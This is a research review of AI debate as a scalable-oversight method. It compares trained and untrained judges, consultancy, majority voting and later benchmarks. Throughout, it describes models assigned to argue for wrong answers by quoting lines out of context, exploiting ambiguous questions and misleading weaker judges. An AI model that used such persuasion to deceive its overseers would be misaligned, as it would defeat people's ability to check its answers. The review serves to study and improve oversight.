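Supporters of debate can accept all these results, because debate is meant for cases where the judge could not use the full material, such as a large scientific literature. The full-source baseline is a ceiling that experimenters can measure here because a judge could read one of these short stories in twenty minutes. When the judge can't use the full material, the alternatives to debate are an unaided guess or trusting a single expert, and debate beat both in most of these experiments.

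The judges needed little of the text, which supports this reply. The stories in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 27,700 characters, and the human debaters quoted under 1,000 of them in a typical debate. Judges still came within 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling. Michael and colleagues consider this promising for questions that draw on far more material than a judge could get to know.

With enough material, the full-source baseline would no longer be an upper limit on the judge's score after a debate. Suppose a judge scores 50% unaided, 60% when given thousands of pages without enough time to find the relevant ones, and 75% after a debate. Debate would then raise the score by 25 points and the full source by 10, so the formula would give 250% of the gap. That result, with a judge who had access to everything, would be much better evidence for debate than recovering 62% of the gap on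 stories the judge could easily have read.

These experiments do not show whether debate would work as well with much more text. More text would give a dishonest debater more lines to quote out of context and make it harder for an honest one to find the best evidence. Honest debaters' failure to find that evidence was already the most common problem in the debates that judges got wrong. More text would also make a lone consultant's omissions harder to spot, so having an opponent could matter more. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work when the evidence is spread across a much larger body of text, such as published research.

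Checking evidence would also be harder. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, and for fiction that is often enough. But a sentence quoted accurately from a scientific paper may still be wrong or contradicted by other papers. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising far more capable systems will have anything as dependable as the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also point out that a stronger model may have information from its training that it cannot easily cite. A judge would then have to choose between the debaters' claims without quotations to check them against.

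## General-knowledge questions, with untrained and trained judges

In debates on general-knowledge questions, the judge and the debaters all see the same question, and there is no text to quote. Khan and colleagues tried these debates in earlier work and found that they rarely helped. A later study got better results by training the judge.

### Debates between untrained models

In one set of tests, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 play both debaters and the judge on ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate after debate than a single model was with the best of four kinds of prompt: the bare question, the question after five worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to make a plan before solving.

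Taking the best of four scores slightly favours the baseline, because the highest score is partly due to luck. But debate used more computing time and still scored lower than the baseline.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Khan and colleagues do not explain why debate did better there. Perhaps an opponent can easily correct a misconception by naming it, though one exception in ten could also be due to chance.

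GPT-4 scored above 70% unaided on all these benchmarks, which left little room for debate to help. So Khan and colleagues also tried GPQA, the very hard science questions, on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They give no accuracy figure for these debates, but report "anecdotally" that the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive argument and so did not help the judge.

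This is a general problem when one model plays every role. If the judge lacks the knowledge to answer a question, so do the debaters. Debate can therefore help only on questions that the model gets wrong at first but could get right with more thought, and step-by-step prompting can make it think more while using less compute.

Using stronger debaters should avoid this problem, so Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a less capable model from Anthropic. But Claude 2 did no better on MMLU with the debates than without them. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judge was the cause, because they had often seen weaker models misled by trivial features of one side's case, and they recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Results since then have been mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues' experiments showed no consistent gain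 over direct answering when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### Judges that ignore the debate and debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues hid the text because a judge who could read it could disregard the debate transcript. A judge can also disregard the transcript on general-knowledge questions. Suppose the judge gets 85% of the questions right unaided. The debate can raise its score only on the other 15%, and only if the judge recognises that one debater's argument is better than its own first answer. If the judge always trusts its first answer, its score stays at 85%.

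If the judge ignored the transcript, that would explain why debate did not help, but not why it did worse than other methods. For accuracy to fall, the judge must sometimes abandon a right answer, perhaps because a debater argued well for the wrong one. This is a serious risk for a judge that starts with a high score. If debate leads the 85% judge to abandon one in ten of its right answers, the judge loses 8.5 points and must correct more than half of its original mistakes to make up the loss.

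The debaters also had trouble, because it can be very hard to make a persuasive case for a wrong answer on MMLU or on AQuA, another benchmark that Khan and colleagues consider unsuitable for debate. A debater assigned to argue that 17 × 6 is 112, for example, can write out the multiplication and slip in an error, but models often went on to point out the error or concede outright. Khan and colleagues blame RLHF, which encourages models to be honest. They could not stop the concessions by changing the prompts, and small changes sometimes made them more common. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on another 3% of the questions. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate by training it further on examples, but it did not argue convincingly either. They expected better results from models trained only to be helpful.

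Concessions were rarer in debates about the QuALITY stories. A long story usually contains some lines that seem to support the wrong answer, so a debater can defend it without inventing anything.

Concessions make debate look more effective than it is. Let c be the share of debates in which the debater with the wrong answer concedes, and a the judge's accuracy in the rest. If the judge always believes a concession and the debater with the right answer never concedes, then

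accuracy = c + (1 − c)a.

Suppose the judge would score 70% unaided, both on questions where the wrong side concedes and on questions where it doesn't, and learns nothing from debates without a concession. If the wrong side concedes in 40% of debates, accuracy rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%, a gain of 12 points, although no argument changed the judge's mind. If the wrong side always conceded, accuracy would be 100%.

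The formula assumes that the debaters always identify the right answer, but a model can only concede based on its own answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly and always concedes when its assigned answer differs from its own. On the other 20%, the debater with the right answer concedes. A judge who follows the concessions therefore gets the same 80% right as someone who simply asks the model. Training the debaters to win would also discourage them from conceding, so the gain would probably disappear.

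This is why Khan and colleagues advise researchers who want to improve debaters to measure how often the debaters win when arguing both sides of a question, not how accurate the judge is. They also recommend giving both debaters the same prompt, since a model is more likely to concede if its prompt reveals that its answer is wrong.

Concessions did not help the GPT-4 judge in the same-model tests. They showed which answer another copy of GPT-4 would choose, which the judge could have worked out by answering the question itself.

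### Training the judge

A 2024 study posted on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, tested debate again with trained judges. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model, chose the most plausible of the nine wrong options to set against the right one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then defended both answers over three turns. The debaters wrote their opening statements independently, and in later turns they reasoned in a private scratchpad before replying to each other.

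The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, two less capable OpenAI models. The researchers fine-tuned each on 500 complete debates labelled with the right answers. They then tested the judges on 1,000 debates, showing each debate twice with the order of the debaters swapped and averaging the results.

For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge from the same model on the same 500 questions and right answers, but without the debates. Fine-tuning can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to debate, so an untrained judge would have been a poor control. Training gets the model used to the format and the subjects, and might also teach it to recognise the kind of wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose. Both judges have these advantages, so the difference between their scores measures what the transcripts add.

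The table gives each judge's accuracy. In the column for debates between copies, the debaters are untrained copies of the judge's own model. In the last column, GPT-4o wrote four drafts for each turn, and another copy of GPT-4o chose the best.

| Judge | Blind, no debate | Debate between copies of the judge's model | Debate between GPT-4o models | Debate between GPT-4o models, best of four drafts |
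|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | 82.85% | – | – |

GPT-4o's debates made both weaker judges more accurate. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by 6.25 points with the ordinary debates and 6.75 with the best-of-four version. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 4 points with the ordinary debates and 6 with the best-of-four version.

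The researchers do not report error bars. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 points, or a 95% margin of roughly ±2.3 to 2.9 points. If the scores were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of just under 2 points. The real figure is probably a little smaller because the judges answered the same questions. The 6-point gains are therefore about three standard errors from zero, and GPT-3.5's 4-point gain is about two. GPT-3.5's 2-point gain from best-of-four drafts could easily be chance. So could GPT-4o's 3-point gain from debates between copies of itself, which the researchers call not significant. These estimates also leave out any variation from retraining the judges on different examples.

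As a judge, GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself, so it seems to have needed stronger debaters. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between its own copies, about three-quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o's ordinary debates. For GPT-4o mini, most of the benefit must have come from something other than the debaters' greater knowledge.

The gain may have come from seeing the reasoning written out. The blind judge learned to answer questions, apparently without reasoning first. MMLU-Pro includes mathematics and chemistry, where working through a problem helps a great deal, and a debate shows the judge some of that work. Khan and colleagues compared their untrained judges with a baseline that used step-by-step prompting, which is a harder test in this respect. Testing blind judges that can reason before answering, or judges trained on a single explanation,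 would show how much of the gain depends on having two opponents.

The judges may also have learned to tell which answer GPT-4o really believed. The researchers acknowledge that models trained to be helpful and harmless may struggle to argue well for answers they know are false. A half-hearted argument could then reveal the wrong answer much as a concession would, and fine-tuning on 500 labelled debates would be a good way to learn to spot one. GPT-4o mini's scores with GPT-4o's debates, 79.25% and 79.75%, are almost the same as the blind GPT-4o's 79.80%. That is what one would expect if GPT-4o mini had learned to defer to GPT-4o, but a judge could also reach the same score by evaluating the arguments. The study has no consultancy condition, and the researchers do not separate out the questions that GPT-4o would have got wrong.

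There was no gain without training the judge. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did not beat the blind judge with any of the debaters. Training also failed when the 500-debate approach used debaters ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The researchers presume that the judge learned to ignore the debates, which fits Khan and colleagues' account of judges that disregard the transcript. Fine-tuning rewards attention to the arguments only if they are a better guide than the judge's own first answer. The researchers also had no success with untrained judges on GPQA, which has too few questions for fine-tuning.

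The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as Khan and colleagues had found with hidden stories. A reader of the LessWrong study suggested another explanation. The judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so weaker models' debates would have looked less familiar, which alone could have lowered its accuracy. One of the researchers replied that the debaters' persuasiveness ratings were about the same with an untrained judge. The researcher also expected a similar pattern if each debater had its own trained judge, but the team had not run that test, which would be a better one.

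Another reader wanted the judge to check whether the debaters' factual claims were true. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helped on code and logic problems when the judge checked the critic's claims and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Debate among equals, with no judge

Many papers on "multi-agent debate" study a different procedure, a discussion with no judge and no assigned answers to defend. Several models answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own. The final answer is usually the one that most of them give. These experiments test whether discussion makes a group of models more accurate, not whether a weaker judge can supervise them. They are still relevant to debates in which the judge and debaters are the same model, because both methods use extra computing time on a question that one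 copy could have answered alone.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, usually had three copies of ChatGPT discuss a question for two rounds. In one of their examples, a chest contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guesses and gets a total of 225 gems, while the other correctly finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems. After reading the correct solution, the first copy corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds. It reaches 595 in the next round.

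Accuracy on MMLU rose from 63.9% for one copy to 71.1% after discussion, but Du and colleagues did not report a majority vote for comparison. On grade-school mathematics problems, where they did report one, a single copy scored 77%, a majority vote 81%, and discussion 85%. They also found cases where every copy was wrong at first and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote could not have done.

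The vote was at a disadvantage because it counted three answers, while the discussion used up to nine. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the mathematics experiment with the same prompts on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, where Du and colleagues had used 100. Two rounds of discussion scored 83.0%, a vote among three independent answers scored 82.5%, and a vote among nine, the same number as in the discussion, scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that discussion had worked mainly as another way of finding the most consistent answer, and was less efficient than voting.

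Later comparisons mostly support them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that a vote among five models' initial answers beat discussion among the same models on average across seven benchmarks, even though discussion needed more model calls. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models, with nine answers for each method. Voting and discussion tied on MMLU, and voting won on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the models kept reading each other's answers.

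The main evidence on the other side comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, discussion among copies of Llama 3.1 70B beat voting by 1.3 points using a similar amount of compute, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. Discussion also tended to be more efficient when it had more participants than rounds.

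| Comparison | One answer | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 88.2% | 83.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best version) |
| Choi and colleagues, seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best version) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, MMLU, 23 models | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, CommonsenseQA, 23 models | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
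| Wunderlich and colleagues, MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

How discussion compares with voting can depend on the models' token limits. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) gave each model a fixed number of tokens to cover both reading other models' answers and doing its own reasoning. Voting did at least as well as discussion in 93% of 980 matched settings, and discussion was significantly better in 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when the limit was low and nearly disappeared when it was high. Ferreira and colleagues found that long discussions in their own experiments had exceeded the models' input limits without warning. Fixing this removed a 1.8-point deficit for discussion.

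Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why discussion adds so little. Suppose each model divides ten units of belief among the possible answers and puts six on the right one, so that it gives that answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from models with the same beliefs and adds one unit of belief to an answer each time it appears. On average three of the five are right, so its new belief in the right answer is (6 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5), which is still 60%. Individual groups drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the average across groups stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

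This explanation assumes that models count each other's answers without judging the reasoning behind them. Small models may come close to doing this. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in groups of ten, often switched to the most common answer, at rates of up to 85.5%. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each model revise its own answer alone, and was no more accurate. But models sometimes respond to good arguments. In a subset of Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, corrections outnumbered harmful changes, and groups of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round. Even so, a vote among the same number of independent answers was at least as accurate as discussion.

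Discussion may be most useful when the initial answers disagree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a single answer, a three-way vote and a two-model debate with a moderator, each limited to 960 generated tokens. The best method varied with the model and the dataset. On questions that require combining several facts, when Llama 3.1 8B's three votes were all different, it scored 16% by voting and 35% by debate, but there were only 74 such questions. When the votes agreed, debate made almost no difference.

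*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) applies the round-table method to judging. Models with up to 14 billion parameters decided whether solutions were correct, with a reference answer to check them against. The best discussion, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0%, while one copy alone scored 87.8%. The best single judge, a larger model called Phi-4, scored 89.6%, and adding two other strong judges and taking a vote raised that by only 0.06 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a model that was right can switch to another model's confident wrong verdict.

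## Weaker judges on science, mathematics and logic questions

The trained judges in the LessWrong study gained from debates on a single benchmark. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried untrained judges on a much wider range of questions, using nine tasks with 128 questions each and about five million model calls. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so debate could help only if the debaters knew more than the judge or reasoned better. Debate helped very little in these six tasks. Of the four models that served as judges, one did significantly better with debate than alone on the text-only questions, and two did worse.

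### Six tasks without an article

Every question had two answer choices. Where the original benchmark was multiple choice, Kenton and colleagues kept the right answer and picked one of the wrong ones at random.

| Task | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional subjects | The right answer and a random wrong one |
| GPQA | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | The right answer and a random wrong one |
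| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | A true answer and a random false one |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in mathematics | Two Python programs, only one of which gives the right number |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles | Two chains of reasoning, only one of which is sound |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | The right answer and a random wrong one |

A random wrong answer is usually easier to reject than the tempting wrong answers in the debates about hidden stories. This helps a judge working alone, so debate has less room to improve the judge's accuracy.

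For the mathematics task, an older Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote 32 short programs for each problem. The researchers ran them and kept one that gave the right number and one that gave a wrong number. The wrong programs therefore contain mistakes a model made naturally. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the judges, so it had to spot the kind of mistake it tends to make.

PrOntoQA gives a list of simple facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a further statement is true, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". One answer option is the dataset's own chain of reasoning, and the researchers made the other by swapping "is" and "is not". A judge can often catch the false version just by comparing it with the facts line by line.

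Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each question for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. They wrote at the same time, so each saw the other's argument only in the next round. Each turn, a debater wrote four drafts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge read only the finished arguments.

Gemma 7B was the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself was the strongest. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were in between and about equally good. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge on MMMU because the others couldn't process images. By default, the judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

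A generally weaker model may not be weaker on a particular set of questions, which is another reason to test each judge alone, as Carro and colleagues also do.

### One mathematics problem under each protocol

In an invented problem like those in GSM8K, a box holds 30 red and green apples, with six more red than green, and the question is how many are red. One program subtracts six from 30, halves the remaining 24 and adds six, which gives 18. The other halves 30 and adds six, which gives 21.

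In direct answering, the judge sees the problem and both programs and has to pick one. The second program is shorter and looks reasonable. Testing it shows that 21 red apples leave only nine green ones, a difference of 12, but a judge who has to answer in one step may not notice this.

A consultant who has to defend 21 might tell the judge that an even split gives 15 apples of each colour, and that the six extra red ones make 21. If the judge asks how many apples are green, a consultant whose only aim is to persuade may answer 15. The judge then has to notice, without help, that 21 and 15 add up to 36.

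In a debate, the debater defending 18 points out that 21 red apples would leave nine green ones. If the other debater replies that the six extra apples come on top of an even split, the first can answer that this would take 36 apples. The judge then has only one small sum to check.

Debate can help only judges who can follow the sum but would not have done this check without the debate. The experiment had two such judges. A judge who cannot follow the sum may choose whichever debater is more confident.

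### Debate compared with the judge alone

| Judge | Questions | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Five text tasks | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Five text tasks | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Five text tasks | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Five text tasks | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Images | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

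If debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). This is modest evidence, given that there are five comparisons. If they were independent and debate had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result this strong would be 17%.

The gain is probably also small. The five text tasks have 640 questions in total. Suppose GPT-3.5 was right with one method and wrong with the other on a quarter of these. The difference between its two scores would then have a standard error of about two percentage points, and p = 0.037 would correspond to a gain of about four points. Pooling the tasks may hide larger effects on individual tasks, since a gain on mathematics could cancel a loss on general knowledge.

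Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the results from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself is not a test of weaker models supervising stronger ones. They conclude from the GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro results that debate helped slightly or not at all. This seems fair, since the two models were about equally good judges. There is no obvious reason for debate to help only one of them, and a small gain for both would fit the results.

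Gemma 7B would have given better verdicts without hearing any arguments. Such losses also matter, because a developer might not know in advance that a judge was too weak.

The judges may have done badly partly because the task was unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues note that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, which they suspect favours direct answering over weighing two opposing cases. They also found that judges often preferred an answer because of its position in the list, and did so more in debates than with other protocols. They randomised the order, so this bias could not favour the right answer overall, but judges who chose by position were not deciding on the arguments. They suggested fine-tuning judges on debates, which later worked on MMLU-Pro.

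GPT-3.5 had to answer without reasoning first, so its gain, like that of the trained judges in the LessWrong study, may have come mainly from seeing worked solutions. Kenton and colleagues found that letting judges reason before answering usually made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. That could explain lower accuracy in debate or consultancy, but not in direct answering, where the judge sees no one else's reasoning.

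### Why beating consultancy is a low bar

Debate did better than consultancy on these tasks, as it had when judges couldn't read the story. But a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in consultancy hears it only half the time.

When the question rests on a hidden story, consultancy at least gives the judge some information it could not get alone. On a shared question, the judge can often do better by ignoring the consultant. This happened with the image questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was significantly less accurate after consultancy than when it answered directly. (The main text of the paper also describes consultancy as significantly worse than debate on images, but an appendix lists this as the one comparison between them without a low p-value.)

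In one published transcript, the judge rejects the answer of a consultant assigned to argue for the wrong side. The TruthfulQA question asks how many years ago an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant has to argue that it happened in 1996. Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, asks for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant mentions a program called Handtalk but never names the player, and says that records from the period are hard to find. The judge infers from this that the claim is false and chooses 2016. A judge who knew nothing about Go could have asked the same questions, but the same model played both parts, so the judge probably already knew the accepted answer.

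### When the stronger model chooses its side

During training, a model would usually defend the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues imitated this with open consultancy and open debate. For open debate, they reused the debates they had already run and followed the debater assigned the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. The other debater argued against that answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions and 71% of the image questions. The strongest judge was about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy. Weaker judges were less accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, because in debate they less often followed the stronger model's choice, which was usually right.

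But the judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice in open debate. In open consultancy, they believed the consultant about as often when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. Two protocols can have similar accuracy and still differ in this way, as these invented figures show for a model that chooses correctly 84% of the time:

| Protocol | Judge accepts a right choice | Judge accepts a wrong choice | Judge's accuracy |
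|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77.2% |
| Open debate | 85% | 60% | 77.8% |

Accuracy is almost the same in open consultancy and open debate. But if a developer rewards the model whenever the judge accepts its answer, a model in open consultancy earns the reward equally often for right and wrong choices, so it has no reason to correct its mistakes. In open debate, a right choice earns the reward 25 percentage points more often than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with open consultancy could amplify a model's existing errors, and that open debate is less likely to. This difference between the two methods is the best result for debate in their experiments without an article.

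Nobody ran new debates for this comparison, so the opponent always had to attack the chosen answer, even when it was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest also testing debates in which both models choose freely and may agree. They also do not compare these verdicts with the judge's unaided answers on the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong. Open debate could therefore be better than open consultancy at exposing those mistakes and still be no better than letting the judge answer alone.

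Judges were also worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. The consultant may also argue more convincingly for a mistake it actually makes. In either case, experiments that assign the wrong answer at random understate how hard the judge's job would be during training.

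### Rounds, drafts and stronger debaters

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one did not significantly change the judges' accuracy. As with the hidden stories, the judges seem to have learned what they could from the opening statements, before either side had rebutted the other.

Having the debaters write four drafts per turn instead of one also made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy, though it made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues regard both results as mildly bad signs for debate as a training method. Picking the most persuasive of several drafts is a rough substitute for training a model to win, so one would hope it would improve the verdicts. However, trained debaters might make better use of later rounds.

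Other changes mattered little. Judges were not significantly more accurate after seeing six worked examples. It also didn't matter whether the debaters took turns or wrote at the same time, although taking turns gives one debater the last word.

Kenton and colleagues compared debaters of different strength by running one-round debates between Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and rating each model with the Elo system used in chess. On tasks with articles, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. On text tasks without articles, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy depended less on who was debating. The researchers suggest that the judge relies less on the debaters when they have no article to tell it about.

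Every debater won more often when defending the right answer, especially on the tasks without an article. This is weaker evidence that debate favours honesty than it seems, because a judge that already knew most of the answers would favour the honest side even without reading the arguments. If better arguments were the cause, the honest side's advantage should also grow with the debaters' skill, but it did not clearly do so.

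### Where the failed debates went wrong

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Half were about PrOntoQA's logic puzzles and half about TruthfulQA questions.

| Main cause of the mistake | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error by the judge | 11 | 1 |
| Poor arguments from the honest debater | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater read in its own favour | 0 | 6 |
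| Judge misled into considering only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Judge would have needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In the logic debates, the judge could see the whole problem. When the judge answered incorrectly, the honest debater had usually pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, so better debaters would not have fixed most of these mistakes. Debates about stories hidden from the judge usually failed because the honest debater had not quoted the decisive line.

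These failures are evidence against the idea that a judge only needs to check a small step. PrOntoQA's steps are very simple, and this judge was the same model as the debaters, so it should have been able to find the flaw they found. But 12 mistakes are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and a sample of only mistakes cannot show how often a debater's correction prevented one.

Ambiguous questions partly explain the TruthfulQA failures. If a question has two reasonable readings, a debater can defend the supposedly wrong answer without saying anything false, and a judge who agrees may not be making much of a mistake. Such questions also lower the scores of judges working alone, but debate can make the problem worse because one side has a strong incentive to find an unusual reading and argue for it.

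### The same science questions with and without an explanation

The experiment uses GPQA in two versions. In the first, the judge and debaters see only the question, while in the second, the debaters can also read the expert's explanation. A judge working alone has the same task in both versions, so if debate helps more in the second, the cause should be something the debaters got from the explanation.

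This comes close to a controlled test of private information. Comparing debates about science fiction with debates about arithmetic is less controlled, because they also differ in subject, difficulty and how much the judge already knows.

Kenton and colleagues plot accuracy for each version of GPQA but test for significance only across groups of tasks. In the group with articles, which includes GPQA with the explanation, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. In the group of text tasks without articles, which includes GPQA without the explanation, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5. These results fit the idea that most of the benefit came from the debaters' private information, although the other tasks in each group also affect them.

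Even a large difference between the two versions of GPQA would have more than one explanation. The expert's text gives both debaters the right answer and the reasons for it, as well as facts. The debater on the wrong side then has to quote from a text that refutes its answer, which makes the judge's choice easier. A program also confirms that the quotations are genuine, while a debater's claims have no comparable support when there is no text.

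An expert's explanation is also much like what a more capable debater would already know. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro often had to argue about science it did not understand well, which was also a problem in GPT-4's debates on GPQA. Results without the explanation may therefore understate how much debaters with real expertise could help a judge. Testing this would require debaters that can reliably answer the questions without an explanation, and a judge that cannot.

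Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, mainly because they tested it only on models that had not been trained for it. The debaters had also gone through RLHF, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. The judges were models standing in for people, so the experiment did not test whether people could follow the arguments of a system far more capable than themselves.

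### Later tests with weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues suggested trying other kinds of gap between debaters and judge, such as giving tools to only one side. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tested this on 100 GSM8K problems, using GPT-4o mini without a calculator as the judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

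They argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of these problems, so a judge who believed whatever it chose would score above 90% without supervising anything. Their own measure, the agent score difference, compares how well a model does when it argues for the truth with how well it does when it argues for a falsehood. In its simplest form this is

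log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model defends it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model defends that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A score of zero means that the model gains nothing by being honest.

The published results use squared errors instead of logarithms:

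| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |
| One argument for one side, with no questions | 1.229 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |

For a judge working alone or after a debate with simultaneous turns, this score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge gives to the right answer. So p was about 81% when the judge answered alone and about 85% after these debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their test as small.

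The calculator probably contributed little to this result. The wrong answers were written under instructions to misunderstand the problem and avoid simple arithmetic errors, because the debaters would have calculators. The debaters were also generally stronger models than the judge, and the averages combine debaters with and without the calculator. The judge had to answer without writing out any working. A judge that could work through a grade-school problem step by step might well have scored above 81% on its own.

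Consultancy did far worse than no help, which is another reason not to use it as the main baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, since a one-sided argument without questions did much better. But the consultants, unlike the models that wrote a single argument, were also told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

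Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many more judges. Thirteen models served as both debaters and judges, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The judges could not see the articles for QuALITY and BoolQ, but on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA they had the same material as the debaters. On both TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues find this promising, but they did not test the judges without debates, and a more capable model would choose more right answers even if it ignored the arguments. They also estimate that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 rating points stronger than the judge, compared with 9% to 14% in three other oversight games. This comparison makes debate look better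 than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, whereas random play in the other games almost never succeeds.

A more discouraging result comes from questions at the limit of what the debaters know. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, SuperGPQA and HLE. They kept only questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In standard debate, each model had to keep defending its first answer, and judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

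Jiang and colleagues then let the models cooperate. After each exchange, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%. However, a judge will usually accept an answer that both models support, so the result depends mainly on the models. Suppose they agree on the right answer half the time, agree on the wrong one a quarter of the time and otherwise still disagree. A judge who accepts every agreed answer and guesses at random on the rest will score 62.5% without understanding any of the questions.

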